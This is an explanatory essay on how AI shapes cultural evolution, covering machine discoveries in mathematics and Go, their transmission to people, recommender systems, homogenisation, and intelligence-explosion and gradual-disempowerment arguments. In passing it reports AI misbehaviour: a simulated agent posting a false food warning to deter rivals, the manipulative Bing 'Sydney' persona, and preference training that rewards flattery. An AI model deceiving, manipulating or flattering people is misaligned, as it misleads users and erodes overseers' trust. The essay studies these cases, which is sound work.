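Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. The refutation included a proof that the software Lean had checked step by step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month. One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. This conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers had been open since 1859.

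Two companies' systems refuting the same hypothesis in the same month resembles Darwin and Wallace's independent discovery of natural selection. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, report that researchers can partly predict such twin discoveries from the surrounding scientific community's publications. They infer that a field's existing ideas determine much of what its members are likely to find next. The AI systems had learned from much the same human literature, which may have enabled both to find the algorithm. The overlap may also have arisen simply because the companies were working on the same famous problems.

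AI was the main source of the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. Many computer scientists had believed the hypothesis, so few were trying to refute it, and people might not have found a way to do so for a long time. But people had posed the problem, shown why it mattered and written the mathematics from which the systems learned. People also improved on the machine's discovery with the simpler proofs.

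People may not be able to do this for every result. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting because, according to its programme committee, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous meetings each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. A separate group of researchers urged universities to consider only a few of a job candidate's recent papers and to test how well the candidate understands them.

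A program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct even if no one knows why the result is true. People could then use the theorem without understanding it, as Tukanoan cooks follow the steps that make manioc safe without knowing why they work. But if Mokyr is right that sustained invention depends on knowing why things work, and only AI systems have that knowledge, the next advance will have to come from them too. Experts quickly studied a result as famous as the 3-SAT algorithm, but no one is likely to give the same attention to thousands of minor theorems.

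AI contributes to variation across culture as a whole. It has become the main source of some of the most celebrated new results in mathematics, but people still supply most new laws, customs, jokes and religious ideas, or at least most of those that others take up.

### How people keep or lose a machine's discovery

A discovery becomes part of human culture only if people learn it and pass it on. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the gap between human and AI play narrowed only slightly after players could study AlphaGo's published games. It narrowed much more after free programs appeared that let players see how the AI evaluated each possible move. Players can use these programs to analyze positions from their own games, which they could not do with a record of AlphaGo's games.

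Even when people learn a machine's solution, the next learners may not keep it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a puzzle in which players move between six locations. Each move adds or subtracts points, and players try to get the highest total they can in eight moves. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even when later gains would more than make up for it.

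The 177 participants played in chains of eight. Each person watched the previous player's route, saw its score, then had 15 seconds to enter a route through the same network. In half of the 1,600 chains, an algorithm played second. The experimenters had tuned it to perform about as well as people but to favour routes with early losses.

In puzzles where accepting early losses led to higher scores, the first person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players who had not followed one. The second person's advantage was about 13 points, too small to distinguish clearly from chance, and later players had none. Participants copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from humans with equally good scores. Distrust of machines cannot explain this, because participants did not know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm. They also copied less from people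 whose routes contained large losses. The algorithm's solutions disappeared because they went against most learners' habit of avoiding such losses.

Three years later, a group that included some of the same researchers proposed three conditions for such discoveries to last (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*). The strategy must be hard for people to discover, they must be able to learn it and teach it to others, and its advantage must be easy to see.

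They designed a task that met all three. Players made ten moves through a network that came into view only as they moved. Always taking the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650. Everyone faced different networks, so learners had to pick up the general strategy rather than copy a particular route.

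The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, machine players that had learned the task by trial and error took three of the eight places in the first generation. All players in later generations were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched that player's solutions and tried to repeat them. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

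Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machine players, 90 per cent of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. Nine of these 15 populations still had the strategy in the last generation, three human generations after anyone had learned directly from a machine. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players in each generation wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, so they could state the strategy as well as follow it.

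The 2025 learners had several advantages over the 2022 learners. They could choose whom to copy, the rewards for the better strategy were large, and one rule worked in every network. There were also more of them. Suppose each learner has an even chance of learning a strategy. In a chain of six people, the strategy reaches the end only one time in 64, because a single failure breaks the chain. In a generation of eight people who all see the strategy, at least one person learns it 255 times in 256. As in Henrich's butterfly example, more connections make up for unreliable learning.

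The result is encouraging for human culture, but the experimenters chose a task that suited their purpose. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help and could not pass on more complicated ones. The populations that had started with machines also lost some of their advantage, which fell from about 400 points in the first human generation after the machines to about 230 in the fourth. It might have fallen further without new examples from machines.

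Some machine knowledge may be too complex for people to absorb. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human method, but by 2025 it had not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold. *Machine culture* suggests that scientists might in future collect more data for such programs instead of refining their theories and teaching them to students. Biologists would then lose the predictions if they lost the program.

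Researchers can try to teach people what an AI system has learned. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for chess concepts that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, used and people did not. Chess grandmasters could apply some of them after seeing only a few examples. Grandmasters already know a great deal about chess, so this doesn't show that beginners, or experts in less orderly subjects, could do the same.

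### Words from chatbots

Chatbots pass on culture too, sometimes without anyone intending to learn from them. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates of how much text people write with AI's help. Researchers used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, AI helped write about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent in corporate ones. AI use has grown since, so current shares are probably higher.

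The influence extends to speech. A study that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted talk since ChatGPT came out. That could be a coincidence, because words go in and out of fashion anyway, but the same study found that people briefly exposed to a chatbot's choice of words began to use those words themselves. In another study, people wrote about a public issue with an AI that favoured one side. The AI's slant affected both their arguments and the opinions they gave afterwards.

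AI is therefore one of the sources people learn culture from. A person may learn a phrase, a recipe or some algebra from a chatbot, but children still learn to speak mainly from the people around them, and most office workers learn from colleagues how their workplace really runs. AI is closer to being the main source in professional Go, where serious players now rely on programs for teaching and for reviewing their games. Chatbots also mostly pass on what people have written.

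### What spreads

In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the twentieth century, criticised a reply in a popular opening. Professionals had been playing the move increasingly often and winning a respectable share of those games. Beheim recounts that it disappeared from professional play soon after his criticism. Today a player can have a program evaluate any move within seconds.

Outside games, AI affects selection mainly through recommender systems, which rank the videos, songs, products or people that a user sees. Content filtering compares items with each other, so someone who has bought running shoes sees running shorts at a similar price. Collaborative filtering compares users. If Anna and Ben have liked the same films and albums, and Ben also likes a certain novel, the system can recommend the novel to Anna without any information about what kind of book it is.

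Many systems also rank items by popularity, which can turn an accidental lead into a lasting one. Suppose two equally good songs have 55 and 45 listeners. If the service puts the more popular song first, and 70 per cent of new listeners choose the top song, its share will rise towards 70 per cent. *Machine culture* reports a similar effect on Twitter, now X, where recommendations of whom to follow disproportionately benefited the most popular users.

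People also select among machines. Companies and customers choose which models to use, and human raters mark which of a chatbot's answers they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give more answers like those. This training may make the chatbot more helpful, but it can also reward flattery, since people often prefer to hear that they are right.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". On large platforms, AI does most of the initial sorting, because nobody could look through millions of videos. But the companies set the goal, usually to keep users watching or clicking, and users decide what to watch, share and imitate. Early research on "filter bubbles" treated algorithms as the decisive influence on what people see online. Later work gave more weight to users' own choices,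 which the algorithms partly follow. Nobody has separated the two effects for culture as a whole. AI at least contributes to selection and may already be the main source of it on some platforms, but most selection of laws, marriage customs and professional standards happens elsewhere.

### Loss of variety

If millions of people take advice from a few similar AI systems, they may end up doing similar things. Selection would then have fewer variants to act on, and inventors would have fewer ideas to combine.

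In a survey of chess experts reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent agreed that heavy reliance on AI has made playing styles more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found less variety in openings among players on an online chess platform who had received more AI feedback on their games. Players who seek a lot of feedback may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that AI made them more alike.

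The history of Go is a useful check on such findings. Beheim measures variety by the effective number of openings, which accounts for how common each one is. Two equally common openings count as 2, but if one makes up 90 per cent of games, they count as only about 1.4. By this measure, variety among professionals was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when the new programs arrived. Go players had already moved from many small communities into a few large ones, and Beheim finds that variety is greatest when the population is neither very small nor very large. A decline in variety since AI appeared may therefore have begun for other reasons, and a program that recommends unfamiliar moves can increase variety.

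The evidence that AI makes work more uniform is clearer for writing. In one experiment that Liapis and Panagopoulos describe, writers who could use ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. In another, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Each writer may therefore benefit while readers get less variety. Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they don't show whether a literature would become more uniform over decades.

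AI systems can produce unusual work if someone asks for it or designs them to produce it. The Go programs were trained to win games, so their training rewarded strange moves that worked. A language model trained to continue human text tends to favour common phrases and ideas. How AI affects variety therefore depends partly on what its developers train it to do.

### When relying on AI pays

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models what happens over many generations if AI makes people's work both better and more alike. In the model, people use AI either as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

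The model extends the one Henrich used for Tasmania, in which α is how far the typical learner falls short of the expert and β is the spread of results. AI reduces both, so learners make smaller mistakes but are also less likely to surpass the expert by luck or experiment. In the main comparison, complementary use of AI reduces α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substitution halves both.

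For a population of 1,000, with α at 7 and β at 1 when nobody uses AI, Henrich's equation gives these results:

| Use of AI | Average learner compared with the person copied | Change in the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.4 | +0.5 |
| Complement | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| Substitute | −3.2 | +0.2 |

Letting AI do the work (substitution) is the best choice for the average learner, who gets much closer to the expert. But if everyone makes that choice, the skill grows more slowly than it would without AI, and much more slowly than with complementary use. Substitution halves both α and β, so it halves the change in skill whatever the starting values. It could therefore hold back a thriving craft, but also help to preserve a dying one by halving the rate of decline.

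In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations that used AI as a substitute were ahead at first, but those that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. People in the model tend to adopt the habits of whoever is currently more skilled than they are, so when everyone can learn from everyone else, substitution becomes the dominant use.

Strong group boundaries can allow complementary use of AI to win out over substitution. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in three groups. One group started with no AI users, one with 10 per cent using AI as a complement, and one with 10 per cent using it as a substitute. When people took their habits of AI use almost entirely from their own group, the group with complementary users had time to outperform the others, which then copied its habits. This happened reliably only when at least about nine in ten encounters were within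 the group. With weaker boundaries, substitution spread to every group before its long-term disadvantage became visible.

A boundary that strong is uncommon among people who share the internet, and Hanson's worry that the world's cultures are merging applies here too. Also, people in the model can copy another group's way of using AI but not its skills. A real firm that relies on substitution could copy a more inventive rival's products without changing its own habits, which would reduce the rival's reward for limiting substitution.

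The most doubtful assumption is that AI always narrows what people produce. That fits the experiments on story writing, but the system that found the 3-SAT algorithm added something people might not have discovered for decades. Zhong and colleagues accept that their model and Henrich's lack strong empirical support, and that better AI might restore the lost variety. They expect heavy use of AI to be less risky where the goal is clear, as in Go, than where people have to discover new goals.

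Institutions can maintain such boundaries without cutting people off from one another. STOC lets authors use as much AI as they like but requires one of them to explain each paper on video. If enough conferences and employers required this, researchers would have a reason to keep using AI as a complement, even when using it as a substitute would let them write papers faster.

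## Whether AI systems could build up culture without people

The STOC conference can require an author to explain a proof because people still run it. If AI systems learned from one another and kept whatever passed their own tests, results could accumulate without anyone understanding them, and culture would no longer depend on people. Whether this is possible depends largely on how much of AI systems' ability comes from what people have already written.

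### A library or an inventor

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to see large models, such as those behind chatbots, mainly as intelligent agents. They start from the fact that people depend on what others have learned. Writing, print and internet search give people access to information others have produced. Markets and bureaucracies also reorganize that information. A price, for example, summarizes information about how hard a thing is to make and how much others want it, so a buyer doesn't have to know the details.

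Technologies such as print and markets work only because individual people can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. Without such people, there would be nothing new to pass on. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models lack these abilities. A language model estimates which words are likely to follow others in a large body of human text, and uses those estimates to produce more text. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the chatbot's answers. Farrell and colleagues therefore class large models with these technologies, and expect that making the models bigger won't turn them into agents.

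If Farrell and colleagues are right, a society of language models without people could rearrange the culture it already had but would add little to it. They allow that a different kind of artificial system might one day learn about the world as people do, since human brains manage it. Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four authors, restated the view in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They add that a statistical model trained to do well on average does worse in rare or new situations, which is where a culture's new variants come from. Evans, another of the four, has since given AI a more active part. He, Guilbeault and their colleagues still call AI a cultural technology, but one with dynamics of its own. They argue that AI has made culture harder to forecast, because the systems researchers use to measure culture now also help to change it.

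The British mathematician I. J. Good reached a very different conclusion in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's machine could depend heavily on human culture at the start but would need nothing more from people afterwards. The argument also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability on some scale, and each later one adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, all the redesigns together can never add more than 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 points. If *r* is 1.1, the first 20 alone add about 570. Nobody knows what *r* would be for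 AI, or whether it would stay the same.

### What an inheritance saves

In 2017 the software engineer François Chollet, who created a popular tool for building neural networks, published an essay arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

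Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, surroundings and a culture as well as a brain, and that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". In his view, most of people's ability to solve problems lies in their books, computers and institutions, so a better brain would soon be limited by everything around it. Civilization has been improving its tools for thinking for thousands of years, but by his measure progress has only been linear, because some other part of the system always becomes the bottleneck. He expects AI to join this process without greatly speeding it up.

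Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would have ruled out humans. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that no ape ever could. He also rejects the claim about linear progress, since the world economy has grown exponentially. He agrees that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but says it doesn't follow that it needs a lot.

He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance that the next flip is heads is

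(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Someone who has inherited this fact predicts well from the first flip. A newcomer with only the formula starts with an estimate of 50 per cent, but after 73 heads in 100 flips the estimate is 74/102, or 72.5 per cent, which is nearly right. The newcomer could also have used the formula to estimate the rate for a coin that landed heads only 7 per cent of the time.

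The heir gained 100 flips' worth of experience, so the value of an inheritance depends on how hard that experience is to get firsthand. Flips are quick and safe, but working out how to process manioc from scratch is slow and deadly. An AI could probably do without human culture where trials are quick and safe and their results are clear. Elsewhere it would need either that culture or a long time.

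### Three days of Go

Yudkowsky's main evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that AlphaGo Zero, unlike the earlier program, began with only the rules.

Its neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are useless, so the program plays at random. Before each move it explores 1,600 possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried. This search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes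 the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself. A professional who played 1,000 games a year would need 4,900 years to match that. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program played better within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and eventually played new variations of its own more often. It was slow to learn the "ladder", a pattern of captures that human beginners learn almost immediately.

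*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) showed that a similar program could also learn chess and shogi. People had designed the training procedure and the program never redesigned it, so this was not an intelligence explosion. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that abilities can grow very fast even without self-improvement, and admits that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

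AlphaGo Zero shows that machines can do more than rearrange what people have made. It comes close to cumulative culture as Mesoudi and Thornton describe it, since each version of the network learned from the previous version's games and played better. But its progress resembles that of the homing pigeons they discuss, because the goal never changed. Go can also be simulated perfectly, a program playing itself always has an opponent of the right strength, and the rules settle who won. People invented the game and decided what counts as winning. A program can't use self-play to learn whether cousins should be allowed to marry, because no rule determines which answer wins.

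### Training by results

Language models begin with human text, but developers now also train them on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, tests can check computer code, and Lean can check formal proofs. Nobody has to show the model how to solve these problems. It makes many attempts at each one, the program marks them, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

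In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained in this way without human examples of step-by-step reasoning. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-teaching, except that DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics.

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well machines solve unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the rise of "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, receives feedback and revises it. The winning entry in the 2025 contest still scored only 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The next test, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents into simple video games without instructions. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models got lost in these games because they relied on memorization and retrieval.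 According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people could solve every game when the test launched in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

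Chollet's explanation no longer fits the best models, and neither does the comparison with a library. The algorithm that an AI found for 3-SAT was not in any human text. But games, code and proofs all have clear measures of success, whereas nobody can write a program that checks whether a joke is funny or a law is just. For these, developers rely on human ratings, or on another model trained to imitate those ratings, so people still set the standard. Other questions are answered too late to help much in training. For example, a government can find out whether a pension reform worked, but only once, after decades.

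### Exact copies

An AI system's skill is stored in a file, which engineers can copy exactly to thousands of machines within hours. If one system learns to do something new, all the others can have the same ability the next day. A surgeon, by contrast, trains for more than a decade, and her skill is lost when she dies. In Henrich's models, most learners fall short of the person they copy, and exact copying removes that loss.

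AI systems may also work together more closely than people can. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who coordinated online with the help of strong players. MIRI's reply to Chollet cites this game as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, presumably because people can convey so little to each other through speech. AI systems can exchange whole files, which might let a group of them achieve much more than its members could separately.

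But exact copies tend to have the same ideas. If each approach to a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand independent approaches will work. If a thousand copies come up with only ten different approaches, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. Copying a file also replaces what the receiving machine had learned. When further training has taught two copies different skills, engineers have no reliable way to combine those skills in one model, so the copies may have to teach each other through examples, as people do.

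Variety can also disappear when models learn from other models' writing. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text the previous one had produced. The models lost rare material first, and their output eventually became repetitive and confused.

Chance alone can cause such a loss. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts tells a certain story, and each new model learns from 1,000 of the previous model's texts and tells each story as often as it appeared in them. The chance that none of the first 1,000 texts contains the story is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Once the story is gone, no later model can learn it. The chance that it disappears within ten generations is about 84 per cent.

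The decay is much milder if developers keep some of the original human text in every round of training, and other researchers have found that models can avoid it if developers add new text to the old instead of replacing it. Testing also helps. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept improving, because the rules determined the result of each one. The winning team in the 2025 ARC contest relied heavily on artificial training data. AI systems left to themselves would therefore be most likely to preserve and improve the parts of culture they could test, while the rest would survive only as long as the systems kept the old records.

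### A society that leaves notes

The philosopher Levy argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that we have less to fear from an explosion of machine intelligence than many think, because cumulative culture is central to our success as a species. This conclusion depends partly on whether machines can develop a cumulative culture of their own.

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tested this in a simulated world. Twenty agents, all controlled by the same fairly small language model, each start with 50 units of energy on a 50-by-50 grid. They lose one unit per step and gain more by eating. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It can move, talk to its neighbours, give them energy or steal theirs, and spend energy to produce offspring, which inherit its personality with random changes.

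Agents can also write notes, which other agents that come to the same square can read, edit, take or destroy. The language model doesn't learn during a run, and an agent carries only a short memo from one step to the next. Knowledge can outlast an agent only in the notes or in what it has told others.

The researchers ran the simulation five times under each of eight conditions, for up to 3,000 steps or until every agent was dead. A separate AI system read the records afterwards, scored each note for novelty and traced which notes had built on earlier ones. These are the results for six of the conditions:

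| Condition | Average survival, in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (scarce food, short memory, free choice of goals) | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can't read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents told only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

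Culture accumulated best under the standard condition, where the longest chain of notes building on one another averaged 175 notes. One such chain began with greetings and offers to cooperate. Later agents turned these into a list of joint projects, then a procedure for sharing energy, and finally a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. Agents elsewhere wrote guides that assigned jobs by personality, sending the curious to explore and the anxious to handle safety. Late in one run, some agents posted notes ordering everyone to report to a "command hub", and others responded with manifestos for freedom. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep others out of its way.

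Only about 0.2 per cent of notes scored high for novelty under the standard condition. The share was five times as large where food was plentiful, but agents there built less on earlier notes, and their longest chains had an average length of 102.

Agents told to be creative wrote the most notes but neglected food and offspring, and their populations died out after about one lifetime. Populations whose agents saw more of the past also died out sooner, which *TerraLingua* attributes to the extra information the agents had to handle. Populations with plentiful food fought more and died out even sooner. Food may not be the cause, because these agents also saw more of the past (the last 20 steps).

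*TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative culture is not unique to biological systems. The study measured how long the chains were and how complex the notes became, but cumulative culture also requires later notes to be more useful, and the study didn't measure that. The populations that couldn't read notes survived the longest. The agents' plans, manifestos and wikis also came from a model that had learned these forms from human writing. Their society therefore built on a human inheritance, as Farrell and colleagues would expect, though without further help from people.

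### Shared habits without shared memory

AI agents can also establish conventions that nobody chose for them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and asked both to pick a name from a list, awarding points if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet populations settled on a single name. Populations sometimes favoured particular names even when agents tested alone showed no preference, and a committed minority could overturn an established choice. This is cultural evolution without people, but it isn't cumulative, because one name works as well as another.

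Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had 1.5 million registered agents. Agents there debated their own consciousness and founded a religion about crustaceans, but people may have written some of the posts. The security company Wiz found that some 17,000 people were behind the agents, and that the site couldn't tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents barely adapted to one another and that none gained lasting influence. It attributed this to the lack of a shared social memory, which the notes had supplied in *TerraLingua*. A shared record that agents can edit may therefore matter more for producing culture than the number of agents.

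### AI that works on AI

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. If the intelligence explosion Good described ever happens, it will probably begin with this work. AI research also suits cumulative culture well, because researchers can often test an idea by running code, and one system can copy another's working code exactly.

An early case shows how bottlenecks can limit the gains. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had made one operation used in training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This cut the total training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the operation had taken up only about a twentieth of it. In general, if a fraction *f* of some work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

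1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI researchers spent half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster would only about double their pace. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that researchers sped up a thousandfold might make progress 50 times faster. By the same arithmetic, waiting could take up no more than about 2 per cent of the time the work takes at normal thinking speed. He expected researchers to reduce their waiting towards that level by choosing smaller experiments. The arithmetic assumes that they keep working in the old way, but faster thinkers might well find such shortcuts.

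AI research is not yet cumulative culture without people. AI systems produce many of the new variants and learn from what earlier systems wrote, but people still set the main goals, allocate the computing power and decide which models to train and release. The data centres would also soon stop without people to supply electricity and make repairs, but that is little evidence of where the ideas come from. People could keep building the power stations and paying the bills long after they had stopped contributing much to the findings.

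## Whether culture shaped by AI would still serve people

People could benefit from a culture they no longer made, just as patients benefit from drugs they could not have discovered. But culture has always had to meet people's needs to some extent, because it has depended on people to exist. AI could end that dependence, and researchers disagree about what would happen then.

### Culture without human hosts

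Songs, customs and beliefs have so far survived only because people learned them and passed them on. Even a book has no effect until somebody reads it. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that culture's dependence on people has protected them, and that AI could remove this protection. They described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power.

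*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) recounts how this is expected to happen. AI replaces workers and takes over economic decisions. Governments come to rely on AI systems and lose their democratic character. In culture, a flood of AI-generated material changes what spreads. Each loss can make the others worse, since companies that profit from AI can also pay for stories and laws that favour it.

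A custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to disappear with them. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) calls this a "weak but real guardrail" against the most destructive customs. But AI systems can now write stories, choose which ones people see, and respond to one another's work. If they can keep a cultural variant going among themselves, it can survive even if it leaves people dead, unemployed or unhappy. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI produces and tests variants much faster than people do, so societies would have less time to learn which ones are harmful.

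A sect that forbids its members to have children shows how the old limit works. It has to replace its members with converts. If each generation recruits only half as many people as it has members, a sect of 1,000 falls to 500, then 250, and eventually dies out. Suppose AI preachers, which cost almost nothing to run, recruit another 1,000 people every generation, however few members remain. The next generation then has 0.5*F* + 1,000 members, where *F* is the current number, and membership settles at 2,000. The doctrine is no better for its followers than before, but its survival no longer depends on how many followers it has.

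Sahoo illustrates the danger with Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Nobody had programmed the persona, but users tried to bring it out. Their conversations appeared in news articles and social media posts, which developers could use to train later models. Researchers found it easy to prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney. Sahoo concludes that AI training, rather than people, had spread the persona.

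Sydney is weak evidence that a character can spread through AI models without human help. People provoked Sydney, wrote about it and later asked other models to imitate it. Models can also play Hamlet on request, but that does not show that Hamlet is spreading without human help. It would be much stronger evidence if later models had started to behave like Sydney unprompted, and had continued even though their developers and users wanted them to stop. Sydney does show that a chatbot can originate a character that nobody intended, and that later models can reproduce it.

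The need for human hosts also never prevented culture from doing great harm. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists some of the purges rulers have used to suppress rival beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people in three years. An ideology can survive as long as enough of its followers do, even if they kill everyone else.

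People also did not choose most of the large changes in their history. No one decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states and slavery would follow. We should therefore compare a culture shaped by AI with the culture people have had, not with one that they controlled and that served them well. Kulveit and colleagues' argument still holds in a narrower form, because AI systems could carry on an ideology even after it had killed everyone, which was impossible when only people could carry one.

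### A loss that hides itself

Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to describe a process in which AI gradually takes over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about cultural variants, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. People notice when they can't find work, and they may notice when their votes stop mattering, but Sahoo argues that they might not notice losing their culture, because culture shapes what they want.

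Sahoo thinks the deepest change would come when AI replaces people as partners in conversation. Friends, teachers and people they argue with help people work out what they value. If AI companions and tutors took over these roles, values could change with much less influence from other people's experience. Someone who grew up with endlessly patient AI companions might find human friends tiresome and still be satisfied with life. Her grandparents might call this a terrible loss, but she would see no reason to campaign against it.

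This argument is weak because nothing she could say would count against it. Any complaint would confirm the loss, and contentment would only mean that she couldn't see it. Her grandparents' values also came from a culture, so their disapproval doesn't settle the matter either. Many changes that people now welcome, such as the end of legal slavery, would have horrified some of their ancestors.

Researchers could still look for evidence that depends less on what people have come to want. They could compare health and loneliness in places that adopted AI companions at different times. They could also ask volunteers to live without them for several months and then say which life they preferred. The loss would go completely unnoticed only if it were nearly universal, because foreigners, old people and religious minorities usually remember or practise other ways of living.

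Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture, a weighted average of how much popular culture people make, how much of the selection they do, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how varied AI's output is. With equal weights, if the share of popular culture made by people fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the index would fall by 15 points. The index would measure who shapes culture, but not whether culture serves people. For example, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge would get the highest possible score on the first three components, because AI played no part in its culture.

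Sahoo also wants citizens chosen by lot to set binding rules for new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them. Acting early makes sense if people may later lose the wish to object. But if people can't notice this loss, the citizens can't be certain that it hasn't already begun to affect their own judgement.

### Owners, customers and kings

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario need AI that is already misaligned, meaning it pursues aims people didn't want it to have. The critique predicts that if AI is well aligned, power will become concentrated among a few people rather than leave human control altogether.

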